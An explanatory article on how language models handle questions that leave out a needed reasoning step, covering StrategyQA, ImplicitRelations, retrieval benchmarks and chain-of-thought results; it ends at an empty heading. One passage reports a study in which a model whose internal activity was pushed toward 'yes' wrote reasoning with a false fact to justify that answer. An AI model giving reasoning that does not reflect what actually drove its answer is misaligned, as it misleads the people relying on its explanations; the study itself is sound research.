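# Implicit-information reasoning in language models: questions that leave out a needed step

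## What it means for a question to leave out a step

Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, largely by asking them questions. Some questions spell out everything that has to be established to answer them, while others leave part of it out. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the explicit question "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" with the implicit "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

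Answering either question takes the same three steps: finding out when Aristotle lived, finding out when the laptop appeared, and checking whether the dates overlap. The longer question includes all three. Its main clause contains the first look-up, its "when" clause contains the second, and the word "when" indicates the comparison. The shorter question doesn't mention dates, so the answerer has to think of comparing them.

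A question's *decomposition* is an ordered list of simple sub-questions that together answer it. In Geva and colleagues' scheme, each sub-question is either a look-up, which a short passage of text can answer, or a logical operation on earlier results, and the last one gives the final answer. A question is *explicit* if its wording names every step needed to answer it, and *implicit* if it does not.

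The two Aristotle questions take the same steps to answer but don't mean the same thing. Being alive at the right time is necessary for using a laptop but does not prove that anyone used one. The dates answer the shorter question only because they rule the laptop out. If Aristotle had died in 2010, comparing the dates would not have answered it. *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models* (Katz, Geva and Berant, 2022) contains a pair of questions related in the same way: "Was Linnaeus alive when Darwin published Origin of Species?" and "Did Linnaeus edit Darwin's draft of Origin of Species?" Finding the missing step therefore involves some judgement about which fact is likely to be decisive.

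### A test by vocabulary

Geva and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for telling explicit questions from implicit ones. A question is explicit if its decomposition can be written using only the question's own words, their inflections, and function words such as "is" and "the", and implicit if the steps need new content words.

"Are sharks faster than crabs?" counts as explicit because the question contains the key words for every step, which are to find how fast sharks are, find how fast crabs are, and compare the two speeds. "Can the President of Mexico vote in New Mexico primaries?" counts as implicit. Its steps are to find the citizenship that New Mexico requires of voters, find the citizenship that Mexico requires of its president, and check whether they match. The word "citizenship" does not appear in the question, so an answerer has to think of it to know what to look up.

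This rule is only a rule of thumb. Geva and colleagues call an exact definition elusive because people can phrase the same step in so many ways. For example, StrategyQA, their set of implicit yes/no questions, includes "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" in the version distributed by the Allen Institute for AI. The official steps are to find the sea's maximum depth, find how deep sunlight can penetrate, and compare the two. The question counts as implicit because "maximum" and "penetrate" don't appear in it. But if the steps used "deepest" and "travel" instead, they would mean the same thing and contain hardly any words that the question lacks.

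Another difficulty is that a question can have more than one decomposition. Geva and colleagues class "Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica?" as implicit because the answer follows from Antarctica's climate. But one could also look up how many watermelons each place grows and compare the two numbers, which needs almost no new vocabulary and has exactly the same form as the shark question. The two cases presumably differ in which facts are available. Geva and colleagues required that Wikipedia contain the answer to every look-up, and it is far more likely to give the speed of a shark than a watermelon count for Antarctica. They make the same point about Aristotle's laptop, where an annotator could propose checking a list of the items Aristotle used, but nobody has such a list.

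So the test applies to decompositions that somebody could actually carry out, and that depends on which facts are available. People also reason through the same question in different ways. Katz and colleagues had several annotators write down the missing links for each question and then examined a sample of 60. In 76% of the sample, the annotators agreed or differed only in wording; in the other 24%, they had followed different lines of reasoning. The distinction is still useful, since most people would classify the shark and President of Mexico questions the same way, but "implicit" comes in degrees, and a fixed list of missing steps is sometimes only one of several possible lists.

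### Sub-questions, preconditions and rules

The Aristotle question leaves out a sub-question. A question can also leave out a precondition, something that must be true for a plan to reach its goal. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions of this kind. Its main example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, when the car must be there to be washed. It also mentions a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document. An unstated condition that decides the answer is a *hidden constraint*.

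Someone who misses the sub-question in the Aristotle question has no argument for either answer, but someone who misses the precondition in the car-wash question still has a plausible reason to walk, because the distance is short. A noticeable detail that suggests an answer, such as the short distance, is a *cue*. A cue can make a question look complete when it is not.

The vocabulary test also handles preconditions badly. The car-wash question omits the step of checking whether the car will be at the car wash, but that step can be written using only words already in the question. The test would therefore count the question as explicit, even though nothing in its wording indicates that the car's location needs checking. The broader criterion, whether the wording names the step, covers both cases.

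Puzzles can also leave out a rule that the solver has never met and must work out from examples. The best-known tests of this are the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, a series that the AI researcher François Chollet created. In a very small puzzle from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, each of three worked examples shows a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell turning into a grid with all four cells in that colour. The solver then gets a grid with one cell in a fourth colour and has to produce the result. The rule is to fill the grid with whatever colour is present. Without the examples, erasing the coloured cell or moving it to the opposite corner would be just as reasonable, and general knowledge wouldn't help the solver choose.

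The question about Aristotle's laptop comes with no examples to study, and the answerer very likely already knew that Aristotle lived in antiquity and that laptops are recent. Both this question and the car-wash question require the answerer to notice that something they already know is relevant, whereas the grid puzzle requires the solver to discover a rule.

Experiments give some reason to treat rule discovery as a separate skill. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on altered arithmetic, either stating the new rule in words or only showing examples of it. Most models given the rule and no examples did better than a model given 512 examples and no rule. After checking whether models were dismissing the odd examples as noise, the study attributed the failures to difficulty inferring the rule. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models play text games whose hidden rules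 could be learned only from demonstrations. The models showed a real ability to learn these rules, but it was limited and uneven across tasks.

That ability has since improved quickly. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's series, replaces the static grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. Chollet (2026) reported that the leading systems scored below 1% on it in March, while people could solve every game. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. These scores are weak evidence about implicit questions, which are hard because the answerer must supply outside knowledge that the question does not ask for. Chollet's games avoid language and outside knowledge by design. Research on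 implicit questions concerns missing sub-questions and missing preconditions.

### Two meanings of "implicit reasoning"

Researchers use the phrase "implicit reasoning" in two ways that are easy to confuse. Geva and colleagues apply it to questions whose wording leaves out the reasoning needed to answer them, while others apply it to models that reason without writing their reasoning down.

*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), defines implicit reasoning formally. A model receives an input *x*, goes through intermediate steps *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ, and produces an answer *a* that depends on both the input and the steps. The reasoning is explicit if the model writes the steps out as text before the answer, which is usually called *chain of thought*. It is implicit if the steps remain inside the model as patterns of numerical activity and only *a*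 appears. An implicit question, by contrast, is one whose *x* leaves out a needed step, whether or not the model writes that step out.

Reasoning can be implicit when the question is explicit, and vice versa. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on facts about invented people and then asked questions such as "Who is the instructor of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps, so their reasoning was implicit. The question was fully explicit because it stated both steps, which were to find Jennifer's instructor and then that person's instructor. By contrast, a model that writes a paragraph about Aristotle's dates before answering "no" is reasoning explicitly about an implicit question.

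Yao and colleagues' results also show that a question can be hard even when its wording omits nothing. On the larger of their two datasets, learning three-link chains took ten times as many training questions as they had used for two-link chains, and learning four-link chains took a hundred times as many. Most of that increase came from the larger number of possible combinations of relations. A model might fail an implicit question for a similar reason, so a wrong answer alone does not prove that it overlooked the missing step.

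### Older versions of the problem

In the *Rhetoric* (available in translation from the online library Perseus), Aristotle observes that a speaker need not state a premise that everybody knows, because the hearer will add it. To show that Dorieus won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only say that he won at Olympia, because the audience knows that Olympic victors receive a crown. Logic textbooks now call an argument with an unstated part an enthymeme. Lander University's *Enthymemes* defines the formal version as a two-premise argument that omits one premise or the conclusion.

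The textbook definition is narrower than what Aristotle had in mind. Christof Rapp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme*, points out that Aristotle's advice to be brief does not oblige a speaker to leave out anything the logic requires, and that a short enthymeme can be a complete deduction. The Dorieus example still resembles an implicit question, but the question is harder because a person or model has to find the missing premise without knowing the conclusion, which the audience in the example has already heard.

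A more recent precedent for missing preconditions is what John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the qualification problem. McCarthy had proposed a program that would store common sense as logical sentences and deduce from them what to do. In *Circumscription* (1980), he explained that this is difficult because no one can finish listing the conditions under which an action works. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and somebody will always think of another requirement.

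McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that a boat can be used to cross the river unless something prevents it, and that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If nothing in those facts implies an obstacle such as a missing oar, the program concludes that the boat is usable. Adding a fact, such as a leak, can overturn the conclusion. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. Applied to the car wash, the rule leads to "drive" if the facts under consideration include the need for the car to be there, and "walk" if they don't, but it doesn't require the reasoner to consider that need.

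A person can also consider too many unstated conditions. McCarthy imagines giving someone the old puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-seat boat. The person proposes a bridge, since the puzzle does not rule one out, then a helicopter, and finally objects to the official solution because a sea monster might swallow the boat. This person easily thinks of unstated conditions but has trouble telling which of them matter. McCarthy adds that puzzle solvers avoid such objections by convention, agreeing to assume nothing beyond the text and common sense, whereas someone at a real river should treat the same assumption as a guess. A question about a car wash could be either a puzzle or a request for advice, and its wording does not settle which.

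Recent writers more often connect the car-wash question to the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a system can know which facts stay the same when an action takes place. Jo (2026) makes this link in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, noting that the question never mentions where the car is. The question involves both the frame problem and the problem of preconditions, because a model has to combine the fact that walking leaves the car at home with the fact that the car must be at the car wash to be washed.

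### Four views of the failures

Researchers disagree about what implicit questions measure and why models get them wrong. Some think finding the missing step is a separate ability, which a model can lack even when it knows every fact involved. Others think models often find the step but then fail at retrieving the facts and reasoning over them, a view that Katz and colleagues' experiments support. Other papers, including *The Model Says Walk* and *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), attribute the failure to a familiar cue that outweighs a constraint the model may well know about. Some researchers blame the questions, arguing that wording that omits the deciding condition can allow more than one sensible answer.

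## The view that finding the missing step is a separate ability

Geva and colleagues start from the observation that people rarely say how to answer the questions they ask. Someone who wants to know whether coca would help a nosebleed does not ask whether coca narrows blood vessels and whether that would slow the bleeding. Earlier tests of multi-step reasoning mostly used explicit questions, such as "Was Tom Cruise married to the female star of Inland Empire?", which a model can work through phrase by phrase, first finding the actress and then checking whether Cruise married her. A high score on such questions is evidence that the model can follow a plan, but not that it could have come up with the plan, because the question writer had already supplied it.

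Geva and colleagues use "strategy" to mean "the ability to infer from a question its atomic sub-questions". The case for treating this as a separate ability is that people can know a fact without thinking of it when they need it. A medical student may know that coca narrows blood vessels and still not think of it when a friend's nose bleeds. If models fail in the same way, giving them more facts will not help much, and tests made of explicit questions will not reveal the weakness.

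The cleanest way to test this view would be to ask an implicit and an explicit version of every question, with both versions needing the same facts. Geva and colleagues illustrated their idea with the two Aristotle questions, but they did not build StrategyQA from such pairs. The dataset supports the view less directly, through evidence of how people and search systems handle implicit questions.

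### What StrategyQA contains

StrategyQA has 2,780 yes/no questions. They average just under ten words, compared with 13.7 words in HotpotQA and 15.8 in ComplexWebQuestions, two earlier multi-step datasets. Each question comes with a decomposition averaging about three steps and with Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the answers to the look-up steps.

Paid online workers wrote the questions. Each received the title of a popular Wikipedia page, such as "silk", a short description of it, and the required answer, then wrote a question and the facts needed to answer it. Another worker turned these into a list of steps, and three more searched Wikipedia for paragraphs to support each step. Geva and colleagues gave writers a single term because people who write questions from a whole passage tend to reuse its words, which makes the evidence easy to find. They also rejected questions that models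 of the time could already answer.

The resulting questions need many kinds of reasoning. Physical reasoning, as in "Can human nails carve a statue out of quartz?", was the most common kind in a sample of 100, but it made up only 13%. Biological, historical and temporal questions each made up about a tenth. This variety matters to the argument because a model could handle a dataset full of questions like the Aristotle one by learning to compare dates.

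"Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" has one of the longer decompositions:

1. What kind of battery does a Toyota Prius use?
2. What material is that battery made of?
3. What is the melting point of that material?
4. Can a microwave reach at least that temperature?

Each step after the first needs the answer to the one before it, so nobody can look up the melting point until they know the material. Suppose the look-ups return a nickel-metal hydride battery, then nickel, then a melting point of about 1,455°C. The last step compares that figure with the temperature a microwave can reach. A kitchen microwave heating food stays far below it, so these steps give the answer "no".

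The question mentions neither materials nor temperatures, so an answerer has to think of both. Even with the full list of steps, an answerer needs some judgement, because batteries also contain plastic, which melts at a much lower temperature. Someone who picked plastic at step 2 might well answer "yes".

### Why the omission makes searching harder

A system that answers questions from documents must first find the right ones, and an implicit question contains few words it can search with. For example, in the Allen Institute for AI's StrategyQA record for the Black Sea question, the writer's facts are that the sea is at most 2,212 metres deep and that sunlight does not penetrate below 1,000 metres, so the answer is "no". For the sunlight step, two of the three workers who looked for evidence chose a paragraph from the article "Photic zone" and the third chose one from "Deep sea", but the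 question's most distinctive words, "Black Sea", lead to neither article.

Geva and colleagues measured this difficulty with BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They ran it over Wikipedia and calculated Recall@10, the share of the workers' chosen paragraphs that appeared in the top ten results. They also had experts look for the evidence for 100 questions and showed them the decomposition for half.

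| Searcher | Searching from | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | the question | 0.174 |
| BM25 | a decomposition written by a model | 0.195 |
| BM25 | the decomposition written by a person | 0.282 |
| Experts | the question | 0.513 |
| Experts | the question and its decomposition | 0.586 |

Writing out the steps raised BM25's recall by about 60%, as one would expect if the omission was part of the problem. But the search still missed nearly three quarters of the evidence. When Geva and colleagues examined 50 of the steps, they traced most failures to BM25's literal matching, which can't connect synonyms, for example. In other cases the step contained a placeholder such as "#2" where the search needed the name of a material. A step can therefore be explicit and still share few words with the paragraph that answers it.

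The scores also understate how well the searches worked, because several paragraphs can contain the same fact. Two workers looking for evidence for the same step often chose different paragraphs, and a search that finds an equally good third one gets no credit. The experts' improvement from 0.513 to 0.586 is weak evidence because it compares one set of about 50 questions with another.

The model-written decompositions are more direct evidence on whether finding the step is a separate ability. Geva and colleagues trained BART, a text-generating model from 2019, to produce decompositions from questions. Its output was grammatical and well structured, but the strategy often did not suit the question. For "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?", it produced a plan to find the depth of the sea, find how deep a lifeboat can dive, and compare the two. The plan has the same form as the one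 for sunlight in the Black Sea, but it doesn't suit this question because lifeboats float. BART had learned the form of the plans but not when each one applies, which is the kind of failure we would expect if finding the step is a separate ability. However, BART is small and old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

Finding the missing steps is also only one of the difficulties in StrategyQA. *LakeQA* (2026), a newer benchmark for answering questions from large document collections, describes StrategyQA as testing retrieval, composition and reasoning over implicit evidence together.

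### How well people find the steps

Geva and colleagues answered 100 of the questions themselves, with access to Wikipedia and the option of revealing the decomposition. They got 87% right and needed only 1.25 searches per question on average. In 86% of cases, their explanation followed the same strategy as the decomposition. They attributed ten of their 13 errors to evidence they could not find and the other three to ambiguous questions. They attributed none to failing to think of the steps, so the hard part for them was finding the facts.

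These test-takers were unusually well prepared, since they had designed the dataset and knew that every question was supposed to have a hidden strategy. They also revealed the decomposition for 14% of the questions, which could have inflated the 86%, but not by much. Even if their strategy matched on all 14 of those questions, it still matched on 72 of the other 86, or 84%.

With only 100 questions, sampling error alone puts a range of roughly 79% to 92% around the score of 87%. These experts still did far better than the best 2021 model, which got about 64% without human-written help, but the range is too wide for 87% to serve as a ceiling. A model that scores 91% has not clearly overtaken people. The study also doesn't show how well people outside the research team would do.

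Two members of the team also checked 100 training questions and judged 81% to be both implicit and multi-step. Most of the rest needed several steps but stated them openly. Given the sample size, between 350 and 780 of the 2,780 questions probably fail to test what the dataset is meant to test. Those questions alone could account for a gap of a few points between two models.

In another sample of 100, experts with web access agreed with the official answer in 94% of cases and disagreed in 2%. The other 4% were ambiguous or had no definite answer that the experts could find. The official answers are reliable enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, but scores in the high nineties partly reflect agreement with doubtful answers.

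For a test to measure whether someone found the missing step, people should mostly agree on what that step is. Geva and colleagues had two workers decompose each of 50 questions, and the two followed the same reasoning path on 44 of them. On five questions they took different paths, and on the remaining one, one worker wrote an explicit decomposition. Both paths led to the same answer every time.

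This agreement is probably higher than it would be among people who start from the question alone. The standard decomposition task gave workers the correct answer and the question writer's facts, to show them the strategy the writer had in mind. If the 50 pairs came from that task, both workers had the same strong hint. Katz and colleagues' figure of 76%, from their sample of 60 questions, may be a better estimate, although they compared missing links rather than whole decompositions. Experts who reviewed 100 decompositions also thought that the wording of the steps in 11% might depend on already knowing the answer. The view is about finding the steps, which is harder than writing them down once the answer is known.

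The premise about everyday questions is also hard to test with this dataset. StrategyQA's writers had to build questions around a given term and answer, which might explain questions such as whether an ordinary magnetic compass would make a poor present for one of Santa's elves. Geva and colleagues accept that the mix of skills in their questions may not match that in questions people ask naturally.

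Natural examples are hard to collect. *MoNaCo* (2025), a dataset of questions that each draw on many documents, notes that people tend not to ask search engines complex, time-consuming questions and that most conversations with AI systems are private. Its questions therefore come from people paid to write them on behalf of imagined users. It is still plausible that everyday questions often omit steps, but StrategyQA's figures don't show how often.

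### Moving the unstated fact into the documents

Researchers have since studied the search problem separately. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers searches in which only an inference connects the query to the right document. The survey's example is a query about whether boiled seawater is drinkable, which calls for a document about what happens to dissolved salt when water boils.

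In that example, as in StrategyQA, the question leaves out the connection. *ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses simple queries and leaves the connecting fact out of the documents. For the query "Who was in the UK?", the relevant document says that Lenna was at Big Ben but doesn't mention the UK, so a search system has to connect the two. Other documents require simple arithmetic or converting a phrase such as "seven days ago" into a date.

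A language model wrote the documents, which take the form of chats and forum posts. Taghavi and colleagues kept only those from which a second model could recover the intended fact, and they excluded landmarks whose names give away the country. They arranged the documents in groups of 30. In a landmark group, the texts are similar but each mentions a landmark in a different country, and only one answers the query. Each search covers 50 groups, or 1,500 documents.

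Taghavi and colleagues scored the results with nDCG@10, which is higher when the right document ranks nearer the top. With only one right document, at rank *r*, the score is 100/log₂(*r* + 1) for the first ten ranks and zero below them. First place scores 100, second place about 63, and tenth place about 29. The best of six systems, Dragon+, averaged 14.91, and BM25 averaged 12.24.

A system that always found the right group of 30 and then ordered it at random would score about 15.1. On average, then, the tested systems did no better than one that recognises the speaker or forum thread and guesses from there. Some did better on parts of the test. ReasonIR, a system trained for searches that need reasoning, scored 27.2 on forum posts about landmarks but only 10.5 on chats about them.

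In another experiment, Taghavi and colleagues skipped the search and gave the documents directly to language models. They scored each model by the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in its own answer. With only the right document, OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 92.7%. With the other 29 documents from the group added, its average fell to 55.5%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 88.1% to 22.9%. The inference was easy for these models when they had one text to examine and much harder when they had to find the text it applied to. Both models date from April 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

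ImpliRet partly supports this view by showing that an unstated link can cause a system to fail even when the link is simple and well known. But its queries don't require devising a plan, which is the ability Geva and colleagues had in mind. The main results also don't include a comparison with the same documents rewritten to name the country, so they don't separate the effect of the omission from the difficulty of telling 30 similar texts apart. Wei and colleagues caution more generally that benchmarks written by language models can contain invented details and often get limited checking.

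A later experiment comes close to the missing comparison. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) predicted which names in a document a search system was likely to handle badly, then added versions of the document that included opening paragraphs from Wikipedia about those names. The opening paragraph about a landmark usually says where it is, so these versions often contain the missing fact.

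On ImpliRet's landmark queries, the additions raised the BGE-M3 system's score from 21.1 to 36.2. Adding random Wikipedia passages raised it only to 21.7, so the gain came from the added text's content, not its length. The omission therefore caused some of the failures, but a score of 36.2 leaves most of the difficulty unexplained.

The landmark queries are a favourable case because it is fairly obvious what to add. In *RL-Index*, Lei, Lipka and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add notes to documents explaining what needs each document could meet. They tested it on BRIGHT, a set of 1,384 real queries that require reasoning to match with documents. Scores rose by 9% to 13% in relative terms, from 13.6 to 15.4 for one search system. Such notes are difficult to write partly because they are written before the queries are known, and any document supports far more inferences than a note can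 list.

Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) measured how much this matters in *OBLIQ-Bench*, where one task is to find mathematical problems that can be solved with the same proof technique. Searching the problem text alone gave an nDCG@10 of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding general descriptions, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in advance without knowing the queries, raised the score to 0.138. Descriptions that focused on the proof technique raised it to 0.276, but that figure is an upper bound because the researchers had used the same descriptions to decide which problems matched. The general descriptions recovered only 23% to 35% of the possible gain, depending on the measure. Much of the benefit came from knowing which property of a problem would be relevant.

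This is the best support that the search experiments give to the view, since it separates having information from knowing which part of it to use. But unlike a model answering "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", a model that describes documents in advance has to choose what to mention before it sees the query. Seeing the query made a large difference in another task, where Tchuindjo and colleagues used vague recollections of exchanges in US congressional hearings as queries. The best search method put the right passage in its top ten for 18.5% of them. GPT-5.2 did so for 95.7% when it could read the query alongside a few hundred candidates that included the right passage. The low retrieval scores are thus mainly evidence about search systems, and a language model that already knows the relevant facts may find the missing step much more easily.

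## The view that carrying out the steps is the harder part

On a second view, most failures on implicit questions happen when the model carries out the steps. In the Toyota Prius question, for example, a model can think of every step, from the type of battery to the melting point of its material, and still recall the wrong material or misjudge how hot a microwave gets.

Researchers can test this view by giving a model part of the solution and measuring how much its score rises. If finding the steps were the main difficulty, naming them should raise the score substantially.

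### What each kind of help added in 2021

Geva and colleagues ran this kind of test on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that reads a text and picks an answer without writing anything. They trained it on three other sets of questions, then on StrategyQA, and tested it on 490 new StrategyQA questions.

| What RoBERTa received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answering "no") | 53.9% |
| The question | 63.6% |
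| The question and paragraphs from a search on its wording | 63.6% |
| The question and paragraphs from a search on the human-written steps | 62.0% |
| The question and human-chosen paragraphs | 70.7% |
| Human-chosen paragraphs and the human-written steps | 72.0% |

Given only the question, RoBERTa scored about ten points higher than always answering "no" would. That gain reflects what the model remembered, plus any patterns in the wording that hint at the answer. A version without the earlier training scored only 53.6%, even with search results to read, so the gain depended heavily on that training.

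Search results did not improve accuracy, which is unsurprising because the searches missed much of the evidence. Human-chosen paragraphs, which remove the search problem, raised accuracy by seven points. But they also remove some of the planning problem. For example, putting a paragraph about the depth of the Black Sea next to one about how far sunlight reaches underwater strongly hints that the model should compare two depths. The seven-point gain therefore reflects both kinds of help.

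The last row adds the decomposition. A separate model answered each sub-question, and RoBERTa then answered the final step with those answers filled in. For the Black Sea, that step would read something like "Is 1,000 metres at least 2,212 metres?" Accuracy rose by only another 1.3 points, which could easily be noise on 490 questions. When Geva and colleagues left the placeholders unfilled, so that the final step read like "Is #2 the same as #1?", accuracy was 65.2%, so the form of the last step was of little use without the answers to the earlier ones.

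The paper's abstract gives a score of about 66% for its best model, which matches none of these results. The closest are the 65.2% just mentioned and the 63.6% for the question alone. Only the 63.6% comes from a model working without human-written help, so it is the fairer figure to compare with the experts' 87%.

Even with both the paragraphs and the decomposition, RoBERTa got 28% of the questions wrong. This is consistent with the steps being hard to carry out, but the errors may also have other causes: RoBERTa's input was limited to 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, and some of the sub-answers it was given were probably wrong. A better test would use a stronger model and name the steps without also supplying the facts.

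### Separating the plan from the answer

Katz and colleagues built such a test in 2022. They reduced each look-up step to a pair made up of a concept and a relation. The concept is a phrase copied from the question, and the relation is the property of that concept to look up. For "Can you order an Alfa Romeo at Starbucks?", the pairs are ⟨Alfa Romeo, type of product⟩ and ⟨Starbucks, type of merchandise⟩. The question leaves out the relations. The pairs don't include the final step of checking whether Starbucks sells that type of product.

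Their benchmark, ImplicitRelations, has 615 questions and statements, about 200 from each of three datasets. One is StrategyQA. Another, CREAK, consists of true/false claims about particular people and things, such as "Pantera made music with distorted guitars", which requires the band's genre. The third, CommonsenseQA 2.0, covers general common sense and includes "If you play a cello you cannot join the marching band", where the relation is the posture in which people play the cello. Three to five paid workers wrote the pairs for each item.

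Katz and colleagues then showed a version of GPT-3 sixteen worked examples and asked it to write the pairs for a new question. Scoring the output is difficult because "year founded" and "date of founding" are the same relation in different words. They did it in three steps:

1. Match each concept that the model wrote with the human-written concept closest to it in spelling.
2. Convert the two relation phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, *u* and *v*, and compute their cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is close to 1 when the meanings are close.
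3. Count a human-written relation as covered if the similarity exceeds 0.51.

The coverage score is the share of relations in a human worker's list that the model covered, using the list that fits best. GPT-3 scored 0.53 on StrategyQA, 0.54 on CREAK and 0.59 on CommonsenseQA 2.0, which was 21 to 40 points above a baseline that saw only the concepts. On a separate set of StrategyQA questions, coverage fell only from 0.52 to 0.46 when the worked examples used quite different relations, so GPT-3 wasn't just copying relations from the examples.

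So GPT-3 could often identify what it needed to look up. To test whether this helped it answer, Katz and colleagues gave it the question alone, the question with the human-written pairs, or the question with an instruction to write its own pairs first. The human-written pairs did not raise accuracy on any of the three datasets. Coverage was also almost unrelated to whether GPT-3 answered correctly, with correlations of 0.03 on StrategyQA, −0.02 on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 0.06 on CREAK. Katz and colleagues concluded that finding the relations is not the main obstacle, and suggested that retrieving and reasoning over the facts may be.

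### How much the result proves

The result is striking because GPT-3 had plenty of room to benefit. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a model finds the right relations for a share *f* of the questions, carries them out correctly in a share *e* of those cases, and otherwise guesses between yes and no. Its accuracy is then

*A* = *fe* + (1 − *fe*)/2 = (1 + *fe*)/2.

Katz and colleagues checked 50 StrategyQA outputs by hand and accepted the relations in 60% of them, so *f* is about 0.6. The same version of GPT-3 scored 65.9% on StrategyQA in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which puts *e* at about 0.53. Supplying the relations sets *f* to 1 and should raise accuracy by more than ten points, to around 76%, but no such gain appeared.

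The formula assumes that a model carries out supplied relations as reliably as those it finds itself, which may be false. GPT-3 may have missed the relations mostly on questions about things it knew little about. If so, finding the relations and carrying them out are difficult on the same questions, and removing only one difficulty achieves little. For example, telling a model to look up a property doesn't help if the model doesn't know the property.

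The tests were also small, with 100 questions per dataset, so a real gain of several points could have gone unnoticed. A correlation based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ±0.2. For a model with GPT-3's coverage and accuracy, a correlation of 0.2 would mean answering correctly nearly 20 percentage points more often when it had found the relations. Any one of the three correlations is compatible with a link of that size, but three results near zero make it unlikely.

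Errors in the coverage score would also push the correlations towards zero. In a check of 100 examples, the threshold rejected 12% of relations that meant the same thing and accepted 5% that did not. A sensible relation can also differ from the one the workers chose. For the claim that Formula One competitors know how to drive, the workers chose the type of sport, while GPT-3 proposed the skills required, which seems at least as useful.

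The one exception was CommonsenseQA 2.0, where accuracy rose by 4.5 points when GPT-3 wrote its own relations, although the human-written ones didn't help. The rise was statistically significant across seven repeats, but the repeats used the same 100 questions, so it amounts to four or five extra correct answers. It may be a quirk of those questions, or a model's own relations may lead it towards facts it can recall.

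These results cover a single family of models, whose training data OpenAI has not published. The experiment also tested only one kind of help, in which GPT-3 received the names of the properties and then had to answer without writing down their values or comparing them. Naming the properties to look up was not enough for this model, but the experiment does not show which of the remaining steps went wrong.

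### Writing the steps out

Chain of thought lets a model write down each fact before using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the prompt contains a few worked examples. For the question of whether a pear would sink in water, the reasoning gives the density of a pear, then says that this is lower than water's, so the pear would float. The table shows the largest models' accuracy, in per cent, on StrategyQA and on Sports Understanding, a test of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible.

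| Model | StrategyQA, answer only | StrategyQA, chain of thought | Sports, answer only | Sports, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 69.6 | 82.4 |
| LaMDA | 62.4 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 85.8 |
| Codex | 67.1 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 98.5 |
| PaLM | 68.6 | 77.8 | 80.5 | 95.4 |

On StrategyQA, GPT-3 gained nothing from writing out its reasoning, while PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, gained nine points. The paper's main text gives PaLM's score as 75.6%, which would make the gain seven points. Either score beat the previous best of 69.4%. The effect depended heavily on model size, and the smallest PaLM model, with 8 billion parameters, did slightly worse when it wrote out its reasoning.

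Katz and colleagues tested the same GPT-3 that appears in this table. Neither naming the look-ups nor writing out the reasoning helped it with StrategyQA, so their finding may be partly due to the model as well as to the questions. A model that could use written reasoning, as PaLM could, might also have made better use of the relations.

PaLM's gain from chain of thought could come from carrying out the steps better, as this view suggests, from finding them better, or both. Chain of thought can help with finding steps because a model that starts by writing "The density of a pear" has identified the missing step by writing it.

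The sports results slightly favour the view that finding the steps is hard, because writing out the steps helped more when the prompt had already shown which ones to take. One example in the prompt pairs the footballer João Moutinho with the NFC championship, an American football competition, and the model has to notice that they belong to different sports. Most such sentences seem to need the same check, so the worked examples show the model which plan to use. StrategyQA's questions need many different plans, which a few examples can't cover. All four models gained more on the sports test, with LaMDA gaining 26 points there and 3 on StrategyQA.

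But a shared plan can't be the whole explanation. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested five small models on a sports task and on spotting anachronisms, such as Aristotle using a laptop, which usually requires comparing dates. Chain of thought raised accuracy on the sports task by an average of nine points. On anachronisms, the average gain was about one point, and individual results ranged from a gain of 12 to a loss of 10. The sports facts may have been easier to recall once the model started writing.

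The same study gives a reason to be cautious about written steps in general. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to favour "yes", which changed its answer to a sports question. Its written reasoning then included the false statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In that case, the reasoning served to justify an answer that the intervention had already pushed the model towards.

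The gain is also harder to measure in newer models, because some write out steps even when the prompt asks only for an answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore used two comparisons. In one, the prompt asked for only the final answer. In the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and let the model generate at most 16 tokens, which left almost no room to write out steps.

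### Whether StrategyQA still separates models

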